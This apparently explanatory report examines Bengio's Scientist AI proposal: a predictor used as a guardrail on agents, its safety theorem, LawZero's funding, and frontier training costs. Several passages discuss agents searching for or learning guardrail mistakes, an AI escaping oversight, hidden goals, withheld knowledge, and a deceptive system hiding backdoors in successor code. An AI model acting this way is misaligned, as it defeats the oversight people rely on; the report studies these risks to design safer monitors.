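The last row divides each product by the sum of both. Another thousand posts would hardly change the result, because a false story can produce 2,000 posts almost as easily as 1,000. The readings matter a great deal, because without them the posterior probability that the water is radioactive would be 75%. If one fault could affect all three instruments, that probability would be about 14%.

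Wiblin objected that current models already reject the claim that the Earth is flat, although many people make it. Bengio agreed that models do so when they have learned to recognise a conspiracy theory. He expects Scientist AI to do better on biases that most people share, which current models repeat.

Current models are also more consistent than one might expect. The posterior obeys the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a claim X is an average over its possible explanations z:

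P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models obey this law without any Scientist AI training. In one type of question, each model read about several sources' past accuracy and then estimated how likely a new claim was. In separate conversations, it estimated how likely one source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source was careful and if it was not. Potash combined these estimates and compared the result with the model's direct answer. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models had much larger inconsistencies that rewording the question did not remove.

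Consistency alone is therefore a weak reason to build Scientist AI, since the best conventional models already have much of it, at least on short problems. Consistency also doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model's false answers can be consistent with each other. But Potash found that each model's less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer.

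### Using the Predictor as a guardrail

After training, a user can ask about the lake by requesting the probability of "the water is radioactive" in the factual syntax. In the version Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, the Predictor also returns a confidence interval, a range that indicates how much to trust the estimate.

The same Predictor can check the actions of another AI system. Suppose a software agent maintains a hospital's computers, and the hospital wants to avoid losing patient records. For each action the agent proposes, the Predictor gives an interval for the probability that the action would lose records. The hospital blocks the action if the upper end of that interval exceeds 1% (again an invented number).

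| Proposed action | Estimated probability of losing records | Confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a routine update | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | Allow |
| Move the records to a new database | 0.6% | 0.1% to 5% | Block |
| Delete the only backup | 8% | 5% to 12% | Block |

The guardrail blocks the move to a new database because the estimate is too uncertain, even though it is below 1%. The agent could propose the move again after making a backup.

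The hospital can describe harm in plain English, such as "patient records are lost", instead of defining it in a mathematical formula. The Predictor allows for several meanings. Suppose it gives equal weight to two readings of the phrase, and the action has a 10% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The estimated chance of harm is then 5%, and the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio considers this a large advantage over methods that need an exact definition.

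The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a slightly different rule. It compares the risk if the system releases an answer with the risk if the system withholds it, so a danger that exists either way does not count against the answer. It measures both risks in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α.

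Log-odds give great weight to small changes in the probability of rare events, which suits catastrophes but can produce strange results elsewhere. Raising a risk from 0.05% to 0.2% adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds only about 0.4. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block the first change and allow the second, although the second adds far more expected harm. A low enough α would block both, along with many harmless answers, so a designer would probably want to limit the absolute increase as well.

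The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a guardrail that delayed a hospital's emergency alarm could cause harm. Bengio's team acknowledges this and leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### Building an agent from the Predictor

To turn the Predictor into an agent, a developer would ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal. Suppose the hospital wants to move its records by Friday. One plan has a 95% chance of finishing on time and a 3% chance of losing records, and another has an 85% chance of finishing on time and a 0.3% chance of losing records. If the limit on the risk of losing records were 1%, the agent would choose the second plan. The Predictor would learn to estimate such probabilities from records of what people and other agents did and what followed, rather than from rewards for its own attempts.

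An agent may search through so many actions that it finds the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly clears one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 harmful actions will get about ten past it. An agent trained separately by reinforcement learning could learn where the mistakes are. Bengio proposes using one network as both the agent and the guardrail, and training it so that the agent avoids actions the guardrail is uncertain about. This would help with mistakes that come with a wide confidence interval, but not with confident ones.

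Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail facing a "completely adversarial" agent is "hopeless", and that his answer depends on controlling the training of both. LawZero plans to use its guardrail first to check other companies' agents, whose training it would not control. These agents may not be adversarial in his sense, especially if nobody trains them against the guardrail, but they could become so if their developers reward them for getting more actions approved.

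Wiblin also raised an older worry, that a system which only predicts will be less capable because it cannot learn by experiment. Bengio replied that a good Predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and people or a guarded agent could then run it. He expects Scientist AI to be more capable than conventional models because it would reason in explicit steps and look for causes. His team has published a more modest claim, that an accurate Predictor would keep the information needed to predict the next token as an ordinary model does. The team has not tested either claim.

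### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers.

Bengio's team argues that harm of this kind requires many coordinated mistakes, because the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger on one question after another. There are vastly more ways to make unrelated mistakes than to make the specific ones a harmful plan needs. Training could still produce this dangerous pattern if something rewarded progress towards it, but consequence invariance removes that reward.

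To make this precise, the theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their penalty J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

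The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the dangerous share across all bands is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio's team concedes that nobody can compute either directly.

The team illustrates the case for a small R with a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team warns that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

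Without independence, the probability could be far higher. A single false belief, for example that it is harmless to discourage users from seeing their friends, could cause all 10,000 wrong judgements at once. If 1% of Predictors held it, R could be near 1%. The team replies that such a belief would conflict with much else that the Predictor has to explain, and that training penalises such conflicts. This argument is reasonable for beliefs with many connections to the data, but weaker for a belief that hardly affects any other answer. The team accepts in the paper's appendix that the bound weakens if dangerous errors barely change the penalty.

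The guarantee assumes that R is small in every band, including those where the Predictor is already very accurate. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a network with random weights could do only by incredible luck, which makes this assumption sound safer than it is. A random network that accurate would also be very capable, and researchers could draw random networks indefinitely without finding one. The harmlessness of ordinary random networks is therefore little evidence that R is small in the bands that matter most.

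Researchers could test the assumption by training many Predictors, attacking them and counting the dangerous ones among those with similar penalties. A high count would show that R is not small, but the attacks could miss dangerous Predictors, so a count of zero would not prove that R is small.

A simpler result does not depend on the claims about C and R. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe if a guardrail using the posterior itself would be safe. But this result describes only the end point of training, and real developers have to stop before they reach it.

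### Where the argument could fail

Imperfect training is the most obvious problem. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because training would bring it closer to a single correct solution, whereas conventional models tend to become more deceptive as they grow. But a large network still short of that solution could contain a hidden goal that hardly affects its penalty. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal could cause serious harm only through coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C and R.

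The theorem does not cover ordinary mistakes. A separate proof shows that confident errors become rare with enough training, but it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. The paper recommends wide safety margins and giving no answer when the uncertainty is large.

Small risks can also add up. If 100 approved actions each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, and these increases were additive, the odds would grow about 150-fold. The paper presenting the theorem treats the safety of a whole sequence as a separate assumption, which developers must check for each use. It suggests setting a limit on the total risk across the system's actions.

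#### From mathematics to human affairs

The verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, but many of the most important questions are about people. Nobody can look up what a politician intended or whether an apology was sincere. Wiblin told Bengio that he could imagine the method transferring well to psychology or "completely falling apart".

Bengio replied that the Predictor would still have to estimate whether each claim about people is true, and that its estimates would have to be consistent with the rest of the data. If there were too little data, the Predictor would return a probability far from 0 and 1, which is how he thinks a cautious system should behave.

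That reply has two weaknesses. A guardrail that is uncertain about most human questions would block most actions that affect people, so few customers would use it. It is also hard to check whether the Predictor is uncertain enough, because the same missing facts make these questions hard to learn and their answers hard to grade. Potash's results give some reason for concern. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average inconsistency of 0.08 in log-odds on a simple fault diagnosis described in words, but 0.64 on linked claims from sources of varying reliability, which look more like human affairs. Scientist AI training might correct this, and developers could measure whether it does.

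The paper calls it an empirical premise that factual syntax transfers to such subjects, and proposes tests. Researchers could ask the same question in both syntaxes, reword or translate it, or add a contradiction, and check whether the answers change as they should.

#### Forecasts that influence events

Some predictions change the outcome they predict. Suppose customers trust a system that forecasts the risk of their bank failing. If it forecasts a 5% risk, they stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it forecasts a 90% risk, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk becomes 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system trained only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them.

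The 2025 paper proposed asking for predictions in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. That avoids the problem but gives the wrong answer if people will see the forecast. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what the risk would be if the system announced a particular forecast, such as 5% or 90%. Separate, openly written code then looks for forecasts that would be correct if announced and chooses among them by a published rule, such as which leads to the least harm.

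This moves the choice from the network to people who can inspect the rule, which is an improvement. But the Predictor must still correctly estimate what would happen after announcements that nobody makes, which Fornasiere and colleagues call "an open problem".

#### Guarantees that stop at the Predictor

The theorem does not extend to an agent built from the Predictor, or to several Predictors that interact. LawZero is working on a proof for agents, which the 2026 paper leaves to future work. The published guarantee therefore does not yet apply to agents, the product that most customers want and that would have to compete with the leading models.

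Restrictions that make the Predictor safer could also make it less useful. To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest not letting the public ask how people or other agents would behave, because someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. But businesses need to predict customers and competitors, and governments need to predict how people will respond to a new tax. A national model with this restriction would be of little use for much of their work.

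#### Knowledge that the Predictor does not report

A network may also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. AI safety researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI makes this easier by requiring explanations in ordinary language and by asking about facts instead of what a person would say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may still withhold knowledge but argues that it will not lie. For a guardrail, withholding knowledge of an action's danger can be nearly as bad as lying about it. His team responds that a Predictor which repeatedly left out such knowledge would show the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare.

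### Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme

The main alternative approach to safety by design, guaranteed safe AI, aims for proofs about what a system will do. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in a 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

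For a program that controls a dam's gates, the world model would contain equations for rainfall, inflow and water level. The specification might limit the chance of overflow to one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the program stays within that limit for every situation in the world model. If the world model left out landslides, the proof would still be valid, but a landslide could make the dam overflow.

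For a dam, this is a stronger guarantee than Scientist AI offers, because engineers can inspect each part and check the proof. The approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society.

Britain has funded this approach through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Dalrymple, the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, wanted to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with numerical safety guarantees. ARIA quotes him as saying, "When stakes are high, promising test results aren't enough". Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, that the original aim was to demonstrate the economic value of frontier AI in safety-critical fields.

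In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). In November it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, because the programme's leadership had concluded that it would probably choose no team (ARIA, 2025). The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that the leadership expected many of the abilities it had planned to fund to "come online soon by default".

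ARIA later cancelled that whole part of the programme. It now describes the priorities of *Safeguarded AI* as a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and the use of those tools in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

ARIA's decision makes sense for a programme that aims to prove things about particular systems, since it can use whichever general-purpose model is best at writing programs and proofs. Once an independent checker has verified a proof, it is valid even if the model that wrote it is untrustworthy. But Britain would still depend on other countries' models to produce the proofs, and the programme is not developing a general-purpose model that could replace them.

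## From guardrail to full model: LawZero's plan and its funding

LawZero cannot afford the full-scale Scientist AI it ultimately wants, so it plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on cheaper versions and use the results to persuade companies or governments to pay billions for the full model. Bengio described the steps in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He wants the plan to produce an "anytime answer", meaning that LawZero would have something usable early and could add stronger guarantees if time allowed.

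### The stages of the plan

| Stage | What LawZero would measure | Mathematical guarantee | Timing, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Bengio named no test | None of its own | Short term |
| Guardrail made by fine-tuning an open-weight model | Honesty and ability as fine-tuning continues | Lost | Could come "quickly", given enough engineers |
| Models under ten billion weights, trained from scratch | Honesty and ability, compared with an ordinary model of the same size | Kept for the Predictor, if the theory's assumptions hold | Part of a push over one to two years |
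| Full-scale model trained from scratch, including an agent | Whether it matches the best models | Strongest, if LawZero can extend its proof to agents | Probably years |

LawZero planned to release its contextualisation pipeline first. This is the software that labels the training text. Engineers would label each source as a whole instead of checking each statement. For example, they would label a library of computer-checked proofs as fact and a newspaper archive as a record of what people said.

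Labelling by source makes it practical to process trillions of words, but one bad decision affects everything in that source. If a company invented 100,000 clinical measurements to sell a drug and the pipeline accepted them as fact, all the errors would favour the same false conclusion. Bengio's view that a small percentage of wrong labels would do little harm is more convincing when the mistakes are scattered. He does want to treat scientific data more carefully, perhaps with a separate syntax to record that somebody reported an observation.

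To make the guardrail, LawZero would fine-tune a large open-weight model with the Scientist AI objective and test it for deception at intervals. Bengio hopes the tests will show honesty improving with more fine-tuning while ability stays level.

The guarantee doesn't apply at this stage because it assumes random starting weights. Choosing a model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning would avoid one source of hidden goals, but the model may already have picked up such goals by imitating human text.

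A guardrail without a guarantee could still be useful to a developer that has no better monitor. Interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor itself because other models were less capable. A company that distrusts a model has little reason to trust that model's reports about itself. Wiblin thought a less intelligent but independently built judge might catch things that Mythos would not, and Bengio agreed.

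It is unclear how large such a guardrail would have to be. Bengio said that it needs less training compute than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised today's small monitors, saying that a smarter agent can find their loopholes. When Wiblin suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the cost of training, Bengio called this "roughly right". LawZero could narrow the range by testing guardrails of several sizes against the same agent and counting the harmful actions each one let through.

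The small models trained from scratch would give a cleaner test of the method if LawZero has ordinary models trained on the same data to compare them with. Few developers publish all their training data, so LawZero might have to train the ordinary models too, which is affordable at this size.

A fair comparison must account for computing power as well as data. Scientist AI training includes generating and evaluating explanations, which uses computing power that could otherwise train an ordinary model on more text. If explanations took half the budget, the ordinary model could train on twice as much text for the same money. Bengio does not expect the overall cost to differ much, and this experiment would test that.

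Researchers could also use the small models to test whether the factual syntax works in subjects where the training data contain only people's claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes tests of this kind. For example, researchers could withhold all verified facts about chemistry and train the network only on what chemists had written. They would then ask it chemistry questions in the factual syntax and check the answers against the withheld measurements. Good results would give some hope that the syntax also works in politics and psychology, where verified facts are scarce, although people have more reasons to lie about politics than about chemistry.

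Small models may be too weak to deceive anyone skilfully, so a good honesty score at this size would be weak evidence about larger ones. It would be better to train models with one, three and ten billion weights and check whether the advantage in honesty grows or shrinks with size. If it shrank at each step, spending billions on a full-scale model would be hard to justify.

Bengio said a Scientist AI agent would need about as much training compute and as large a network as the best models of its time. "My little nonprofit wouldn't be able to do that," he told 80,000 Hours. He hopes evidence from the smaller models will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for it.

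### What falling benchmark scores conceal

LawZero has already run into a problem with the comparison because most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after slight fine-tuning on any text. Bengio gave no figures and did not name the models. LawZero does not appear to have published results from any model trained with the Scientist AI objective by early December 2026, so this drop is the closest thing to a public experimental finding about its plan.

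Bengio suspects that developers fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. If he is right, the models are like a student who has memorised last year's exam and might score 80% on it but only 70% on a new one. If studying another subject makes the student forget some of the memorised answers, the score on the old exam falls, even though the student has lost no useful knowledge.

In a hypothetical example, an open-weight model scores 80% before Scientist AI fine-tuning and 69% afterwards. The 11-point drop could come from the new objective, the loss of memorised answers, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers could fine-tune a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text. If that copy scored 71%, they could attribute about two points of the drop to the new objective.

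The second copy is a good control only if both kinds of fine-tuning erase the same amount of memorisation. Fine-tuning could also have caused the fall by damaging real skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a customer would notice that loss. Questions written after the original model's release can distinguish lost skills from lost memorisation, because that model cannot have memorised their answers.

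Because of this problem, critics might blame Scientist AI for losses that any fine-tuning would cause, while LawZero might dismiss a real loss of ability as the model forgetting benchmark answers it had seen in training. An outside body such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute could reduce the second risk by writing the fresh questions and keeping them secret until the test. Models that LawZero trains from scratch avoid much of the problem because LawZero can keep the benchmark questions out of their training data.

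### From donations to government money

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch, with money from philanthropists | About US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation grant | Undisclosed; total passed US$35 million |
| February 2026 | Canadian letter of intent | None stated |
| July 2026 | Nvidia donates computing resources | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Joint commitment by Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

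LawZero (2025) says the Gates Foundation's grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero's philanthropic total had risen by only about US$5 million since its launch. In May 2026 Bengio still put that total at about US$35 million, but he expected negotiations with governments to bring in hundreds of millions "pretty soon".

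Those negotiations had been public since the winter. On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it was seeking.

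Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 gave this support a wider purpose by treating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, as strategic assets. The next month, according to LawZero, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI.

The large commitment came on 16 September. Canada planned to contribute C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus*. At about C$1.50 to the euro, the two contributions total the C$300 million in the headline. The German contribution depended on notification by the European Commission, probably under European Union state aid rules, which often require the Commission to clear a subsidy before a government pays it. Canada's account of Solomon's visit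 to Berlin in early November gave no new funding terms or deadlines.

LawZero plans to use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit. The Canadian government expects the project to create 360 full-time jobs in Canada. That is well above the roughly 200 staff LawZero had in mind in February, so either its plans have grown or the figure includes jobs at other organisations, such as the data centre companies.

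The C$300 million commitment is roughly six times what LawZero had raised from philanthropists, but it would not pay for a full-scale model. It is worth a little over US$200 million, which before any spending on staff is about a fifth of US$1 billion, the lowest estimate mentioned so far for a competitive model. Employing 200 people at C$250,000 a year each (an invented but plausible figure) would cost C$50 million a year, or half the commitment over three years. That would leave C$150 million for computing and everything else, which is ample for training small models from scratch and for a good deal of fine-tuning.

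Canada plans to spend C$150 million on LawZero and has committed up to C$1.6 billion, more than ten times as much, to a stake in Cohere, a conventional developer. The sums are not directly comparable, because the Cohere money buys shares that could rise in value, but the gap suggests that Ottawa sees LawZero as speculative research and Cohere as its main supplier of Canadian-built models.

BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that market and government pressures would not compromise its safety work. It now expects to get most of its money from the governments of Canada and Germany, which want domestic jobs and less dependence on foreign technology. Those aims are compatible with small experiments, but if the experiments succeed, they could conflict with publishing everything, because foreign companies would benefit at least as much as Canadian or German ones.

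### Can a new method skip the race?

To leapfrog is to overtake the leaders by moving straight to a new technology, as countries with few telephone lines did by adopting mobile phones. Bengio answered "Absolutely" when Wiblin suggested that a coalition including Canada, Britain and the European Union might have a chance of doing this in AI. Wiblin's reasoning was that the coalition was unlikely to beat the three biggest American developers with the same methods, but might succeed with a different one that they were not seriously pursuing.

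Bengio thinks the leading companies have plenty of money but neglect his method because fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to current methods. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to an unproven method could fall behind its main rival if the method failed. A small laboratory doesn't face this risk because it has no lead to lose.

LawZero could also benefit from work it does not fund, because Scientist AI can use any type of neural network. For instance, if a company published a better way for models to remember new information, LawZero could adopt it.

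Bengio also expects his method to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because it encourages a model to look for causes, which he argues stay the same even when much else about the world changes. For example, ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. A model that has learned only that they rise together, and not that heat explains both, might wrongly predict that banning ice cream would reduce drownings. Today's models can already explain this example, however, so LawZero would have to show an advantage on problems that they get wrong.

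These arguments give a small laboratory a reason to try a neglected idea, but its chance of overtaking the leaders depends on how much computing power the idea saves. If a leading developer had ten times LawZero's training compute, LawZero would need a method about ten times as efficient to match it, and would fall behind again once the leader adopted that method. Bengio, however, expects similar costs and somewhat better results, and he says the full agent will need as much compute as its rivals.

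Bengio's method might let a country skip the search for safety patches, but the country would still have to spend money on chips. The leapfrog argument is therefore strongest for an organization that already has computing power but lacks a leading model. Wiblin suggested this could be a company that is falling behind with the current approach. Bengio found the idea plausible, though neither named a candidate. A coalition of governments could fill the same role if it were willing to spend billions.

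#### The risk of arriving too late

Delay makes the full-scale model more expensive. If the cost of frontier AI keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, two years of small experiments would multiply the cost of matching the frontier by 4 to about 12. If a frontier model cost US$2 billion today, matching the frontier two years later would cost between US$8 billion and about US$25 billion. Falling chip prices and better algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability, but the frontier keeps moving beyond that level.

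In Britain, ARIA dropped a similar publicly funded project before choosing the £18 million machine-learning team that would carry it out, because ordinary frontier models were quickly acquiring the abilities it had meant to pay for. LawZero faces the same risk if its selling point is better reasoning, but less so if it works on honesty, which does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

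Bengio proposes to address the worry about time by building the guardrail first. Companies could add it to the monitors they already use, which would reduce the risk from their agents while LawZero worked on the full model. He believes this would buy time. It might do so by preventing a disaster, but it would not necessarily slow companies down, since a developer with a better guardrail might feel safe enough to release more powerful agents sooner.

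Bengio also worries that if companies hand AI research over to AI systems, a deceptive system could hide backdoors in its successors' code. A better training method might then come too late to help. Wiblin said the companies were working at a frenetic pace and doubted they would have the capacity to consider even good results. Bengio conceded that they might not pay attention and said LawZero's best option was to provide strong enough evidence.

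#### The risk that richer laboratories copy it

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable than ordinary models because, if it were, he would expect AI companies to be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand his work, which was partly his own fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. His team published it in June 2026, so that explanation is now weaker. The lack of experimental results better explains the lack of investment now, since a company has little reason to retrain a leading model based on a theorem whose main assumptions nobody can check directly.

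If the experiments succeed, other developers could easily copy the method. Bengio thinks his plan should work this way, with companies paying to train the larger systems after LawZero has proved the concept. But a government that wants its own frontier model would be paying for the risky early research, and OpenAI or Anthropic would then build the first full-scale version. That might make the world safer, but the country would still be paying to use a foreign model.

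A successful demonstration could also help governments regulate. Bengio thinks that politicians hesitate to do so because they fear handicapping their own companies. If a small laboratory showed that a safer method produced equally capable models, a government could ask every developer to meet a similar standard, and the objection that safety makes models uncompetitive would be much weaker. A country with a large market could use that evidence without owning a frontier model. However, the evidence would have to come from models large enough that the leading companies could not dismiss it.

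### Germany's other bet on new methods

Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is also running a €125 million contest, the Next Frontier AI Challenge, to create up to three European frontier laboratories. SPRIND wants applicants to look for a new technical approach instead of chasing OpenAI, and describes this as a jump to the next "architectural S-curve", according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026). An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. The hope is that a newcomer can get ahead by starting early on the next curve.

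Ten teams began work in July 2026: three from Germany, two each from Britain, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy (SPRIND (2026)). They do not have to give up shares in return for the money. The contest runs in three rounds, with budgets set out by SPRIND:

| Round | Teams | Length | Money per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 months | About €3 million |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | About €8 million |
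| 3 | 3 | 9 months | About €15.5 million |

A team that gets through all three rounds will receive about €26.5 million, roughly a quarter of what Germany has offered LawZero. After the contest ends in autumn 2028, SPRIND will help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors. That money is uncommitted, much like the billions that Bengio wants for his full-scale model.

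SPRIND's design protects taxpayers better against a single bad idea because it can drop seven of the ten teams and spend over a third of the budget on the three best. In the first seven months, each team must produce early evidence for its central hypothesis, such as a technical report, along with models or code that suggest a new way to scale. Canada and Germany could use LawZero's small models as the same kind of checkpoint by making later payments depend on the models' results.

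SPRIND's contest can succeed even if most of its ten teams fail, but its first-round milestones do not mention safety. Germany could therefore help raise €1 billion for a laboratory whose models are no more honest than today's.

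## What a frontier model costs

Published estimates of the cost of building an AI model range from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions, mostly because they cover different things. The lowest estimates usually cover only the final training run, which produces the weights that people use. The highest also include data centres, staff, years of experiments and every later model needed to stay at the frontier.

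| What the money pays for | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training one usable model well below the frontier | A proposed model for Brazil or Mexico | $8–14 million |
| One final run of 10²⁶ operations | Nvidia H100 chips at $2 to $3 an hour | $140–210 million |
| A year of computing for research, including final runs | Anthropic in 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| A year of running the whole company | Anthropic in 2025 | $9.7 billion |
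| Four years of work to reach the frontier from nothing, including data centres | Leicht's plan for a coalition of middle powers | About $500 billion |

### The final training run

A short formula gives the cost of the chips for a training run:

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the number of operations a chip could do in an hour if it never paused. In practice, chips pause to wait for data and for one another, and utilisation is the share of chip speed that they reach.

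The usual example is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its top speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the numerical precision that developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million to $210 million. About 32,000 H100s could finish the run in 90 days.

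By late 2026 the lower half of that price range was out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second. H100 prices rose again in late November, when the newer B200 chip reached an implied $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about 3.5 times the October price of an H100, but the B200 does only roughly 2.3 times as many operations a second at the same precision. Each operation therefore costs more on a B200, unless the developer can use its faster but less precise arithmetic.

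Utilisation matters as much as price, and 40% is optimistic for a new team. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that two Chinese developers achieved 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining. Those companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same top speed but slower memory and connections between chips. The next table shows what 10²⁶ operations would cost on H100s at three levels of utilisation.

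| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 million | $140 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $225 million | $308 million | $397 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $374 million | $513 million | $661 million |

Reinforcement learning can raise the cost further because the model spends much of this stage generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest ran at 40%, reinforcement learning would take about 56 million chip-hours, as many as pretraining. The whole run would then cost about $306 million at $2.74 per chip-hour.

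A run of this size seems to be enough for a model at or near the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by his colleague Sam McCandlish noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

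Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that its largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A final run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the amount Nesov uses as an illustration, would cost about $570 million at 40% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. A newcomer might also need more operations than Anthropic to get the same result. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

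Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero. That would pay for roughly one training run of 10²⁶ operations if everything went well, with almost nothing left for researchers. The small models LawZero plans to train first would cost far less. For example, training a model with ten billion weights on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about US$1.1 million on H100s at 40% utilisation.

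### Experiments and failed runs

The cost of the final training run does not include the many smaller models that developers train beforehand to compare ideas. It also excludes generating artificial training text, restarting jobs that crash and training some models that developers never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much it adds. They took spending on research computing from the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table applies each company's share to a final training run costing $190 million.

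| Developer | Research computing over one year | Share spent on final runs | Implied total for a $190 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $2.0 billion |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $1.5 billion |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $0.8 billion |

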